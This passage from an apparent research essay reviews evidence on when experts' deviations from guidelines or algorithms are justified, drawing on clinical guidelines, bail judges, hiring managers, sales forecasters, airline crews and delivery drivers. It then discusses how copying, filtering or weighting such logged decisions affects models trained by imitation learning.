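Suppose a bleed is three times as bad as a stroke. In scenario A, treatment does more good than harm in the older group (6 against 5.4) and more harm than good in the younger group (5.4 against 3). In scenario B, it does more harm than good in the older group (8.64 against 6) and more good than harm in the younger group (3 against 2.16). A doctor who withholds the drug from frail old patients and gives it to fitter ones is wrong every time in scenario A and right every time in scenario B, although she does the same thing in both.

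The real data followed this pattern. In scenario A, none of the doctors in the researchers' simulation did better than CHADS2. In scenario B, more than 90% did, and following the guideline could be worse than choosing patients at random. The doctors' reluctance to treat frail patients had looked like a failure to follow the evidence in 2022, but in 2025 the researchers wrote that doctors appeared to weigh benefits against risks, a comparison the score did not include.

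Nobody yet knows which scenario is closer to the truth. When the researchers compared the trials, the harm from the drug rose by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of bleeding risk. The standard error was 0.42, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a steep one. Within the trials, treated patients with a higher predicted risk bled more often, which favours scenario B. But the prediction failed for untreated patients, whose bleeding it was meant to predict, so this result is hard to interpret.

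Even in scenario B, the doctors may have treated too few patients. The researchers tested which way of ranking patients prevented more strokes for a given number of bleeds, and a doctor can rank patients correctly but stop treating too far up the list. In the example, if a bleed is only as bad as a stroke, both groups should get the drug in both scenarios, so withholding it from anyone in either group is an error.

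The researchers also designed a rule for choosing patients without knowing which scenario is true. It makes the worse of the two results as good as possible, which in practice means the treated patients have the same average bleeding risk as patients in general. Chan, in an abstract also titled *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, reports that this rule may do significantly better than doctors do now. By the same worst-case standard, ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them did better than strictly following the known guidelines.

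Behavioural cloning would produce something close to that ranking, because both average out individual doctors' quirks, as averaging did for Goldberg's psychologists. On this evidence, copying the doctors' pooled choices could work better than copying the guideline, but only if the risk of scenario B is worth guarding against.

### Guidelines when nobody knows the probabilities

The economist Charles Manski had worked out much of the theory behind this dispute. Manski (2017), in *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty*, starts with doctors who want the best for their patients and know the true probability of each outcome for patients like them. A guideline can't improve on these doctors' decisions. It can at best reproduce them, and it may do worse if it uses fewer facts than the doctors can see. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*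 (2024) restates this result and adds that it assumes both the doctors and the guideline panels are fully rational.

Guidelines often use fewer facts than a doctor could. Manski's example is an American tool that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from eight facts about her. It counts how many of her close relatives have had the disease but not how many close relatives she has. A woman whose only sister had breast cancer therefore gets the same estimate as a woman with five sisters, one of whom had it, although a doctor could easily ask how many sisters each has.

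Real doctors don't know the true probabilities, as the research in Meehl's tradition shows. Manski accepts that research but doesn't think it settles the matter in favour of guidelines. It mostly compares doctors with statistical predictions, and guideline writers make mistakes too. He especially criticises their "wishful extrapolation", which means applying a trial's results to patients unlike those who took part. The 2022 study checked that its benefits carried over from one trial to another, but had no comparable evidence about harm to high-risk veterans.

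Manski argues that when the probabilities are unknown, there are several reasonable ways to decide but no single best one. Suppose that for every 100 patients, a treatment will either save 3 lives or cause 1 extra death, and nobody knows which. A cautious person can use the maximin rule, which the 2025 study applied to anticoagulants, and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. That person would treat nobody, because then the worst result is no change.

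Someone else might want to minimise her maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what she achieves and what she could have achieved had she known the truth. If she treats nobody, she may fail to save 3 lives per 100 patients, and if she treats everybody, she may lose 1. If she treats a random 75% of patients, her regret is 0.75 lives per 100 in either case, and any other percentage would raise it in one of the two cases.

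Under the regret rule, it can be sensible to treat similar patients differently, though health authorities often regard such variation as a sign of poor care. Manski argues that some variation protects patients as a group from a mistake that everyone makes at once, and that assigning treatments at random also produces an experiment. A developer who finds that doctors gave opposite treatments to near-identical patients therefore can't conclude that some of the doctors made an error. But doctors rarely choose treatments at random, so their disagreements don't automatically provide the evidence that a trial would.

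### Testing whether experts know something extra

Abaluck and colleagues had to estimate a drug's effect before they could judge the doctors. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, don't need such an estimate because they ask a narrower question, whether experts' decisions contain any information about the outcome that the recorded facts don't. Their method, ExpertTest, tests for this information without having to identify it.

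Comparing experts' accuracy with an algorithm's wouldn't show whether the experts know something the algorithm doesn't. An expert, like the clinicians who competed against formulas, can know something extra and still do worse overall because she weighs the recorded facts badly.

The test uses three things for each case. X stands for the recorded facts, Ŷ for the expert's prediction or decision, and Y for what happened. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

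Y ⫫ Ŷ | X

Under this hypothesis, the expert's decision is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts. The hypothesis is true if her decision depends only on the recorded facts and some random variation, but it should be false if she also uses a private fact that affects the outcome.

The test then works in four steps.

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical or as close as possible.
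2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions. The outcomes stay where they are.
3. Count how many decisions are wrong in the resulting dataset. Any other measure of loss would also do. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000, to get 1,000 artificial datasets.
4. Find the share of artificial datasets in which the expert does at least as well as she did in reality, splitting ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

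If the null hypothesis is true and the pairs match exactly, the real dataset is one more random arrangement, so there is no reason for it to have fewer errors than the rest. A very small p-value means the expert was matching decisions to patients in a way that the recorded facts can't explain.

Alur and colleagues tried the test on doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the gut. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back within 30 days. The recorded facts were the nine that make up the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that includes blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin.

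The doctors admitted 86% of patients, but only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, so the doctors' decisions were correct just 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time, but few hospitals would want that rule because it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed hospital, whereas the doctors missed about 1%. A safer rule, admitting everyone who scored above 1, still did slightly better than the doctors. It was correct 60% of the time and missed only 2%.

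Yet the test found strong evidence that the doctors were using information the score leaves out. In 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions led to more errors in 42 pairs and fewer in only 2. The swap made no difference in the other 956, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had used no extra information, the swap would have been as likely to reduce errors as to increase them in each of the 44 pairs where it made a difference. The chance of it increasing errors in at least 42 of them would then be about one in 18 billion. The published p-value is only "less than .001" because the test can't give a smaller figure with 1,000 artificial datasets.

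The doctors may have been using any of a number of facts that the score leaves out. Alur and colleagues give the example of whether a patient takes anticoagulants, which may also be missing from his records but which the doctor can ask him about. Meehl's broken leg example likewise involves a relevant fact that the expert knows and the formula omits.

To apply the same method to deviations, a developer could include the guideline's recommendation among the recorded facts and look at pairs of patients where the expert followed it for one but not the other. If swapping these decisions usually made outcomes worse, the experts probably had reasons that aren't recorded in the log.

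### Where the test stops working

ExpertTest evaluates a group of decisions as a whole and can't identify the good ones. Some of the 42 pairs that favoured the doctors probably did so by luck. A doctor who tosses a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit will sometimes admit the right one. The developer learns that the experts were using extra information, but she can't label any particular record "justified".

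The result also depends on which facts the developer uses to match cases. The doctors in the study beat chance when patients were matched on only the nine facts in the score, so their extra knowledge may have come from elsewhere in the chart, where an algorithm could also have found it. A developer who wants to detect truly private information has to match on everything in the log. But with hundreds of facts about each patient, hardly any two patients are alike, and the pairs become poor matches. Alur and colleagues accept that their method doesn't extend naturally to such data.

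A more serious problem arises when the decision changes the outcome. Suppose doctors can tell which of two patients with identical records is more likely to have a stroke. They give an anticoagulant to the one with a yearly risk of 5% and withhold it from the one with a risk of 1.6%. The drug cuts the first patient's risk to 1.6%, so treated and untreated patients then have strokes at the same rate. Swapping the recorded decisions therefore makes no difference on average, and the test finds no expertise even though the doctors chose perfectly.

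The opposite mistake is possible too. A bleeding patient in a hospital bed may get a procedure that he would have managed without at home. Since the procedure counts as a reason for admission, admitting him could make the decision to admit him look correct. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and they could see whether discharged patients came back. This reduces the problem in their data but doesn't remove it, and they list the effect of decisions on outcomes as an important limitation. It prevents a developer from using outcomes to judge many of the deviations they would most like to judge, because experts often break a rule in order to change the outcome.

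*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) deals with the shortage of matching pairs by grouping patients whom no model in a chosen family can usefully tell apart, even if their facts aren't identical. It checks whether the expert's predictions rise and fall with the outcomes inside each group. If they do, the expert is adding information that those models can't, and even a straight-line formula based on her predictions can improve on those models. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) develops this approach further. The result depends on the family of models, so an expert who adds information to simple models may add nothing to better ones.

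*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts ExpertTest to actions that are meant to change the outcome, using data on college advisers and their students. It tests whether the advisers' actions are associated with students' later results after controlling for the college's administrative data. An association could mean that advisers choose the right students to help, or that the help works on anyone, even students picked at random. The paper therefore treats the association as necessary for what it calls expertly targeted action, but not as proof of it. The test would also miss the doctors whose well-chosen prescriptions evened out stroke rates among their patients.

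A positive result is still useful to a developer, because it suggests that her data lack something the experts relied on. She can try to find out what it was and record it. In the emergency departments, a good first step would be to start recording whether each bleeding patient takes an anticoagulant, then rerun the test with that fact included.

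## Deviation in courts, companies, cockpits and delivery vans

Researchers who judge doctors by their patients' outcomes have to estimate what a different treatment would have done. This is easier in some other lines of work, because many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and many companies store both what a computer recommended and what an employee did instead.

Most of the good evidence from outside medicine is therefore about people overriding software. This isn't quite the same as breaking a written rule, so applying the results to a claims handler and her refund policy takes some care.

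### Judges who overrule a risk score

American bail judges decide whether defendants stay in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Software gave each defendant points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, turned the points into risk scores from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. The judges detained 12% of the defendants the software recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

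A judge may overrule the software just because she is more lenient. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the software at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared how many of those 80 missed a court date or were rearrested before trial with how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have done so.

Some of those 80 low scorers were in jail, so nobody saw what they would have done if released. Random assignment offers a way round this selective labels problem. It gave all the judges a similar mix of defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against her release rate, then extended the line to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group.

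By this measure, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the software, and 69% did worse than if they had picked defendants at random. Misconduct among the people they released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the people they kept in jail would have had a misconduct rate of about 9% if released. The 9% figure is rough because the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point.

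The other 10% of judges did better than the software, and the journal version of the paper gives the same split. That is about six of the 62 judges, but the standard error is 6 percentage points, so the real number could be much smaller or about twice as large. Still, the differences between judges were not just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict her results in the second half.

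To find out what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues had to define that group more loosely, as every judge who was less than 90% likely to be worse than the software. Years of experience, sex, race, party and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the group. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

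The two groups overrode the software about equally often and for seemingly similar defendants, so they probably differed in how they used facts that the score left out. The researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, much as Goldberg had done with his psychologists. The better judges outperformed the model, unlike most of Goldberg's psychologists, and the weaker judges did worse than it. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

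Weaker judges also reacted to other people's crimes. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while out awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few work periods, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the study. The better judges showed no such drop.

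Much of what the better judges knew was available in writing. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a report that mentioned things like homelessness and signs of mental illness. The software ignored these facts, but a developer who obtained the reports could give them to a model.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. Managers were encouraged to use the ratings but could hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a worse colour while one with a better colour went unhired.

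They measured how long people stayed in the job, which matters to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter. But among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires whose stays were 6–7% shorter.

Managers who made more exceptions hired worse people, which suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more should have hired better people. The result doesn't show that every exception was bad.

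A green applicant might also have turned the job down before the manager hired a yellow one. The firms' data didn't include job offers, so the hire would look like an exception. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they used only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely.

They also compared the applicants whom managers chose with those whom managers passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds picked ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows picked ahead of them, though the 4% estimate was imprecise. Where firms recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, which suggests that they were not accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

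The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their hunches were right. These results may therefore not carry over to a foreman who picks his own crew.

### Merchants and sales planners

The hiring study compares managers who chose for themselves how often to make exceptions, so an experiment gives firmer evidence about cause. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could overrule a data-driven decision tool. The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77%.

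Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a new part has little sales history for a tool to learn from, so what a merchant hears from suppliers and garages is more useful. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests having buyers choose which products to stock and the algorithm decide how many go to each shop.

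Sales planners make a similar judgement when they change a computer's forecast of demand. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies, which sold food, medicines, cleaning products and general retail goods. Planners at the food company changed 91% of the forecasts they were given. At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the average error by a modest 3.6 percentage points.

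Large changes to forecasts tended to help, and small ones did little good. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, add that small changes often made forecasts less accurate. Fildes and Goodwin think large changes do better because they are riskier for the planner. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so she makes one only when she has solid information, such as news of a coming sales promotion. She may make a small change just to show that she is doing her job.

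Planners also improved accuracy much more when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it, and more than a third of the increases went the wrong way. For example, if the computer predicts sales of 600, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the error grows from 20 to 70. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales. If the three companies had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6.

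When the retailer's planners raised forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. They were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to rarely run out, which is higher than the most likely sales. The planners had never said this clearly, and Fildes and Goodwin still found fault with their method. But a developer who scored their changes as sales forecasts would have labelled most of them errors because he misunderstood their aim.

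More recent data are similarly mixed. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. They found that changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, with some variation between datasets.

### How an override differs from breaking a rule

A risk score or sales forecast already accounts for some facts about the case. Like many of the formulas that outperformed clinicians, it also tends to come from data on past outcomes, which makes it harder to beat than a committee's written rule. So even if judges do worse than a score built from data on thousands of earlier defendants, a claims handler may still make better decisions than her refund policy would.

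Some tools are more like written rules than others. The bail software added up points from a fixed list, much like the stroke score in the anticoagulant guideline, and anyone could have printed it as a rule. The bail result is therefore better evidence about rules that add up points than about a rule such as "never refund after 30 days", which may exist to stop fraud or to treat customers alike. Studies of overrides usually measure one outcome, so they can miss effects on fraud or equal treatment.

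People are also usually allowed to override software, whereas they can be sacked for breaking a rule. A person who risks her job may deviate only when she is very sure, which would make her deviations better than the average override. She may also hide them, which would keep them out of the log.

Even an optional recommendation can put some of the same pressure on people as a rule. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the risk predictions had not changed. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because the judge can point to the recommendation if a released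 defendant commits a crime.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow software's advice to detain just before the election, and went back to normal soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. A model trained on decisions from those months would learn to follow the software more often, even though the judges had not become any better at telling who was dangerous.

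Studies of overrides can therefore show how well people use facts that a formula leaves out, and which habits worsen their judgement. But we can't infer from them what share of rule-breaking is justified in another job.

### Airline crews

Airlines get evidence about written procedures from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and notes the hazards the crew meets, the errors they make and how they deal with them. One category observers record is intentional non-compliance, in which pilots knowingly depart from procedure, for instance by running through a checklist from memory.

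These audits have found that crews who depart from procedure on purpose tend to make more errors of other kinds on the same flight and to mishandle more of them.

Skipped procedures and other mistakes may occur together for several reasons. Careless pilots may do both, or a rushed or difficult flight may cause both. It's also possible that the skipped procedure would have caught the next mistake. A pilot who does a checklist from memory comes to no harm if everything is set correctly, but if the flaps are in the wrong position, she has skipped the check meant to reveal it. The audits can't fully separate these explanations because nobody assigns crews at random to break procedures.

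The last explanation matters for training data because a developer who looked only at what followed each skipped checklist would find nearly all the omissions harmless, as nurses find with unscanned wristbands. An omission does harm only when a second error happens, and the log may record that error as a separate event.

### Delivery drivers' routes as training data

Amazon has tried to learn from its drivers' deviations. Its software computes a route for each van, but drivers often leave it because they know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together. In March 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a competition to capture this knowledge. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 research teams entered.

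*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data given to competing teams, which included 6,112 routes that drivers had followed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. For each route, teams received the order of the stops, the travel times between them and the delivery windows promised to customers. They then had to predict the order of stops on 3,072 other routes. Predictions scored better the closer they were to what the drivers had done.

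Amazon graded each training route high, medium or low, based on delivery defects, productivity, customer satisfaction and driver experience. It used only high-graded routes for the final test. It therefore selected routes by how good they seemed overall, not by whether they followed its plan. This is a reasonable approach when nobody knows the reason for each turn, but a high-graded route can still contain a bad detour that the grade doesn't reveal.

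*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) describes the method that won the $100,000 first prize. On 1,107 high-graded training routes, the drivers' travel time averaged 204 minutes, compared with 181 for the fastest possible route, so they were accepting about 13% more travel time for some other benefit. The team looked for patterns in what the drivers did and added them one by one as constraints on a program that searches for short routes.

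The patterns concerned Amazon's delivery zones, small areas with about seven stops each. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. They also tended to visit zones in the same order as on earlier routes. For each new route, the program therefore looked up the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with it. The zones' code numbers also often ran in sequence along a route, up one row and down the next.

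| How the program chose the route | Distance from the drivers' routes (0 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Fastest route | 0.070 |
| Fastest route that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| The same, with zone order learned from past routes and zone codes | 0.020 |
| The driver's actual zone order, known in advance | 0.005 |

Knowing the order in which a driver visits zones removes more than 90% of the gap between the fastest route and the route the driver took. By this measure, very little of the gap comes from choices within a zone, where knowledge of a parking space or a locked gate would probably show up.

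To identify a deviation, one needs to know what the person was told to do, but Amazon did not release the routes its software had proposed. The zones and their codes are also Amazon's. Cook and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether their program learned the drivers' deviations or just Amazon's planning.

The competition also rewarded programs for copying drivers whether or not the drivers' choices were good. The drivers' routes missed 647 delivery windows, nearly as many as routes planned without regard for them. When Cook and colleagues made their best program respect the windows, its score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215, so a team that wanted to win had good reason to let its program miss windows. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) makes a similar objection, that the competition did not account for the total cost of a route.

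Other drivers' choices look less worth copying. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) compared couriers' routes across 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai with the best routes calculated from predicted travel times. At the median, the couriers' route had a predicted travel time 54% longer than the best route. Couriers tended to pick the nearest next stop even when this added time later, especially in rush hour or when they had many parcels left. Inexperienced couriers lost the most time.

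The researchers didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so many of these "deviations" were from a route nobody had shown them. A route calculated from travel times also can't account for when customers are at home. Still, the actual journeys were also longer than predicted, which Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take as a sign that the couriers did not know more about the traffic.

### Which deviations helped

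Across these jobs, some features of deviations were associated with better or worse results, and a developer could find several of these features in a log without knowing why anyone deviated.

| Who deviated | Average result | What went with better results | Is it in the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | More misconduct | Attention to drug use, mental health and means | Only if the log includes the reports and bail conditions |
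| Hiring managers | Shorter stays among managers who deviated more | Fewer exceptions | Yes |
| Car-parts merchants | Lower profit | Products with growing sales | Yes |
| Sales planners | Slightly better forecasts in three of four firms | Large changes and downward changes | Yes |
| Shanghai couriers | Longer routes | Experience | Yes, if it identifies the courier |

Good and bad judges overrode the software about equally often, so how often people deviate is a less reliable guide to their skill than the hiring study suggests. Seniority is also unreliable, since it helped couriers but not judges. This may be because couriers get better feedback, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition.

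Several of the harmful deviations matched what the person hoped for, feared or found easy. Planners raised forecasts when they were hopeful, weaker judges detained people after a frightening case, and couriers went to the nearest door. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a study of radiologists who left their assigned order to do quick scans first, which lowered their productivity. A developer could look for this kind of bias by checking whether deviations mostly go in one direction. Such a pattern would not prove the deviations wrong, since the retailer's planners also had a legitimate reason to raise their forecasts.

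Another study they cite looked at warehouse workers who rejected the box size a computer had recommended. Some did so because the recommended packing was impossible, and others because it was more work. A developer could try to tell the two apart by checking the recorded measurements of the goods against the box, but errors in those measurements may be why the computer recommended an impossible packing.

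## Copying, filtering and weighting demonstrations

A developer who can't find out why each expert broke a rule still has to choose whether to copy the records as they are, filter some out, or give some more weight than others. The effect of that choice on a justified deviation depends mostly on whether the log includes the reason for it.

### A thousand patients

Suppose a rule requires that all 1,000 patients get a drug, and experts withhold it from 100. They are right about 70, who are too frail for the drug. The log records frailty for 30 of those 70, while the other 40 look frail at the bedside but have no frailty recorded. The experts make 30 wrong decisions, withholding the drug from ordinary patients who should have had it.

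The example assumes that the experts spot every frail patient and that nothing else in the log distinguishes the 40 or the 30 from everyone else. The model learns the patterns in the log perfectly and then treats another 1,000 patients just like these. All wrong decisions count equally.

If the developer filters out all 100 deviations, every patient left in the data got the drug. A model trained on this data gives the drug to everyone, which is wrong for all 70 frail patients.

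If she keeps everything, the result again depends on how the model chooses its actions. A copier that takes the most common action for each logged description withholds the drug from the 30 patients with logged frailty, as the experts always did. The other 970 patients share the same logged description, and the experts treated 900 of them, so the copier treats all 970, which is the wrong choice for 40 of them.

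A copier that reproduces the experts' frequencies withholds the drug from about 7.2% (70 in 970) of the patients without logged frailty, but picks them at random. It therefore treats about 37 of the 40 patients who should not get the drug, and withholds it from about 67 of the 930 ordinary patients.

| What the developer does | Frail patients treated | Ordinary patients untreated | Wrong decisions |
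|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the experts decide) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Filters out all deviations | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Copies the commonest action | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Copies the frequencies | about 37 | about 67 | about 104 |
| Filters out only the 30 errors, then copies the commonest action | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Filters out only the 30 errors, then copies the frequencies | about 38 | about 40 | about 78 |
| Logs all the frailty, then copies the commonest action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

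Copying the most common action works better than filtering out all the deviations because it keeps the 30 deviations whose reasons are in the log. But even if a perfect filter removed only the errors, the copier would still make 40 wrong decisions. The 40 good examples would remain in its training data, but it can't learn from them because the reasons for them aren't in the log.

If the logs also include frailty, the same copier makes no mistakes and does better than the experts, because the experts' scattered errors are never the most common action.

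### Flagging records that look improbable

Most software for finding mistakes in training data was built for labels such as the name of the animal in a photograph. In a log of decisions, the label is the expert's action. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a widely used three-step method for finding label errors.

1. Train a model on some of the records and use it to predict the labels of the rest. Rotate until every record has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.
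2. For each label, take all the records that carry it and average the probability the model gave it. That average is the label's threshold.
3. Flag a record if the model's probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels reach their thresholds, the most probable one counts.

In the example, the model gives a 92.8% probability of treatment to every patient without logged frailty. All 900 treated patients are in that group, so the threshold for "give" is also 92.8%. The threshold for "withhold" is about 35%. The method therefore flags all 70 untreated cases without logged frailty, of which 40 are justified deviations and 30 are errors. It does not flag the 30 untreated cases with logged frailty, because the model predicts that the experts will withhold the drug in those cases. A real model's probabilities would vary a little between patients, so the method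 might flag only some of the 70, but it could not distinguish the errors from the justified deviations.

Deleting the flagged records cuts the frequency copier's wrong decisions from about 104 to 40. Losing the 40 justified deviations doesn't harm the model, since it couldn't learn from them anyway. But if the developer keeps no copy of them, she loses her evidence that the log lacks something the experts knew, and she can't run the group-level test for private information.

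The method does more damage when the reason for a deviation is in the log but rare. Suppose only one patient in the data is allergic to a drug. The model that predicts his treatment was trained on no examples of that allergy, so it predicts that he will get the drug, and the method flags his doctor's correct decision to withhold it. The method would make the same mistake in Meehl's broken-leg example.

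Northcutt and colleagues assume that each example has one true label, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. A leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard is equally likely to be mislabelled. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes the more general case, in which the chance also depends on the example itself, as harder to fix.

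Doctors' errors are often of this harder kind, because ignorance of a rule tends to cluster. In the example, a clinic that never adopted the rule might withhold the drug from 90 of its 100 ordinary patients. If the log names the clinic, the method flags the 10 correct prescriptions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found the same problem in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. The errors were frequent and mostly in the same direction, so a model trained on them learned the wrong convention and applied it with high confidence. Human reviewers were needed to establish the error rate.

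Newer detectors still depend on what is usual. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) found that no single method was best in every scenario. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) use the features that a neural network extracts from medical images to test whether an image resembles those of another class more than its own. In one case, further training on the corrected data cut the network's errors by 33.8%. But a scan usually has one correct label, so an image that resembles another class may well be in the wrong one, whereas a frail patient's record can resemble an ordinary patient's without being in the wrong class.

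A developer can also reduce the influence of improbable records without deleting them. The usual loss function penalizes the model most for the actions to which it assigns the lowest probability, so rare deviations have a strong effect on training. The loss functions in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) instead give less weight to examples whose labels the model rates as improbable. They improved error detection on artificially corrupted datasets. On a log of demonstrations, they would also give less weight to a rare justified deviation that the model had not yet learned.

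### Weighting experts by estimated skill

A developer might instead judge the people who made the records. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, pointed out that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, dropped that assumption. Their method needs to know who made each demonstration, but not how good anyone is. It models the chance that a demonstrator takes action a in situation s as

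ρ × π\*(a|s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of possible actions)

Here π\* is the best policy, which all the demonstrators share, and ρ is the demonstrator's skill, from 0 (acting at random) to 1 (always following the best policy). Skill can vary with the situation, so someone can be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. The program looks for the policy and the skill levels that together make the demonstrations most probable.

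Suppose two doctors see patients who look identical in the log. Dr A withholds the drug from 2% of her patients and Dr B from 12%. If the best policy is always to give it, the formula puts Dr A's skill at 0.96 and Dr B's at 0.76. Other combinations of policy and skill fit the figures equally well, but all of them rank Dr B lower. Dr B may be careless, or she may be a geriatrician who gets the frailest patients and notices things at the bedside that the log doesn't record. The method can't distinguish these cases because it treats every departure from the shared policy as random. In the 1,000-patient example, it would at best make the same 40 wrong decisions as the simpler copier.

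The method can make good use of a specialist when the reason for deviating is visible. Beliaev and colleagues simulated three demonstrators, each expert at one of three tasks and acting almost entirely at random on the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 and the learned policy scored 0.70, because it learned each task from the demonstrator who was expert at it. But doctors who don't know about an exception don't act at random. If nine doctors always give the drug to patients with a certain logged condition and one specialist always withholds it, the formula fits best when the specialist is treated as the unskilled one.

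The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings. On a simulated obstacle course where only one demonstrator in ten was competent, it scored 0.91 against 0.18 for behavioural cloning. On demonstrations from people of mixed ability steering a robot arm, it averaged 66.4 against 61.6 for a strong form of cloning. It also ranked five groups of chess players by skill from their endgames, and the ranking matched the players' ratings.

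These results are good evidence that the method finds clumsy demonstrators, but little evidence about how it handles private information. In the simulations, the researchers made demonstrators worse by adding random actions, which is exactly what the formula assumes, and in chess both players see the whole board.

In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) scored each demonstration on how well it turned out and on whether the learner could carry it out, which fits the case of the frail patients better. A robot arm with three joints can't copy some movements of an arm with seven, however good they are. Similarly, the doctors were right to withhold the drug from the 40 patients, but a model that can't identify those patients can't copy the decision.

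### Asking annotators to check each other's reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement by asking annotators for their reasons. The annotators read two statements and decided whether the second was true, false or undetermined, given the first. People often disagree about such pairs for good reasons, so an unusual answer isn't necessarily wrong.

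Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four reviewed the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error only if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

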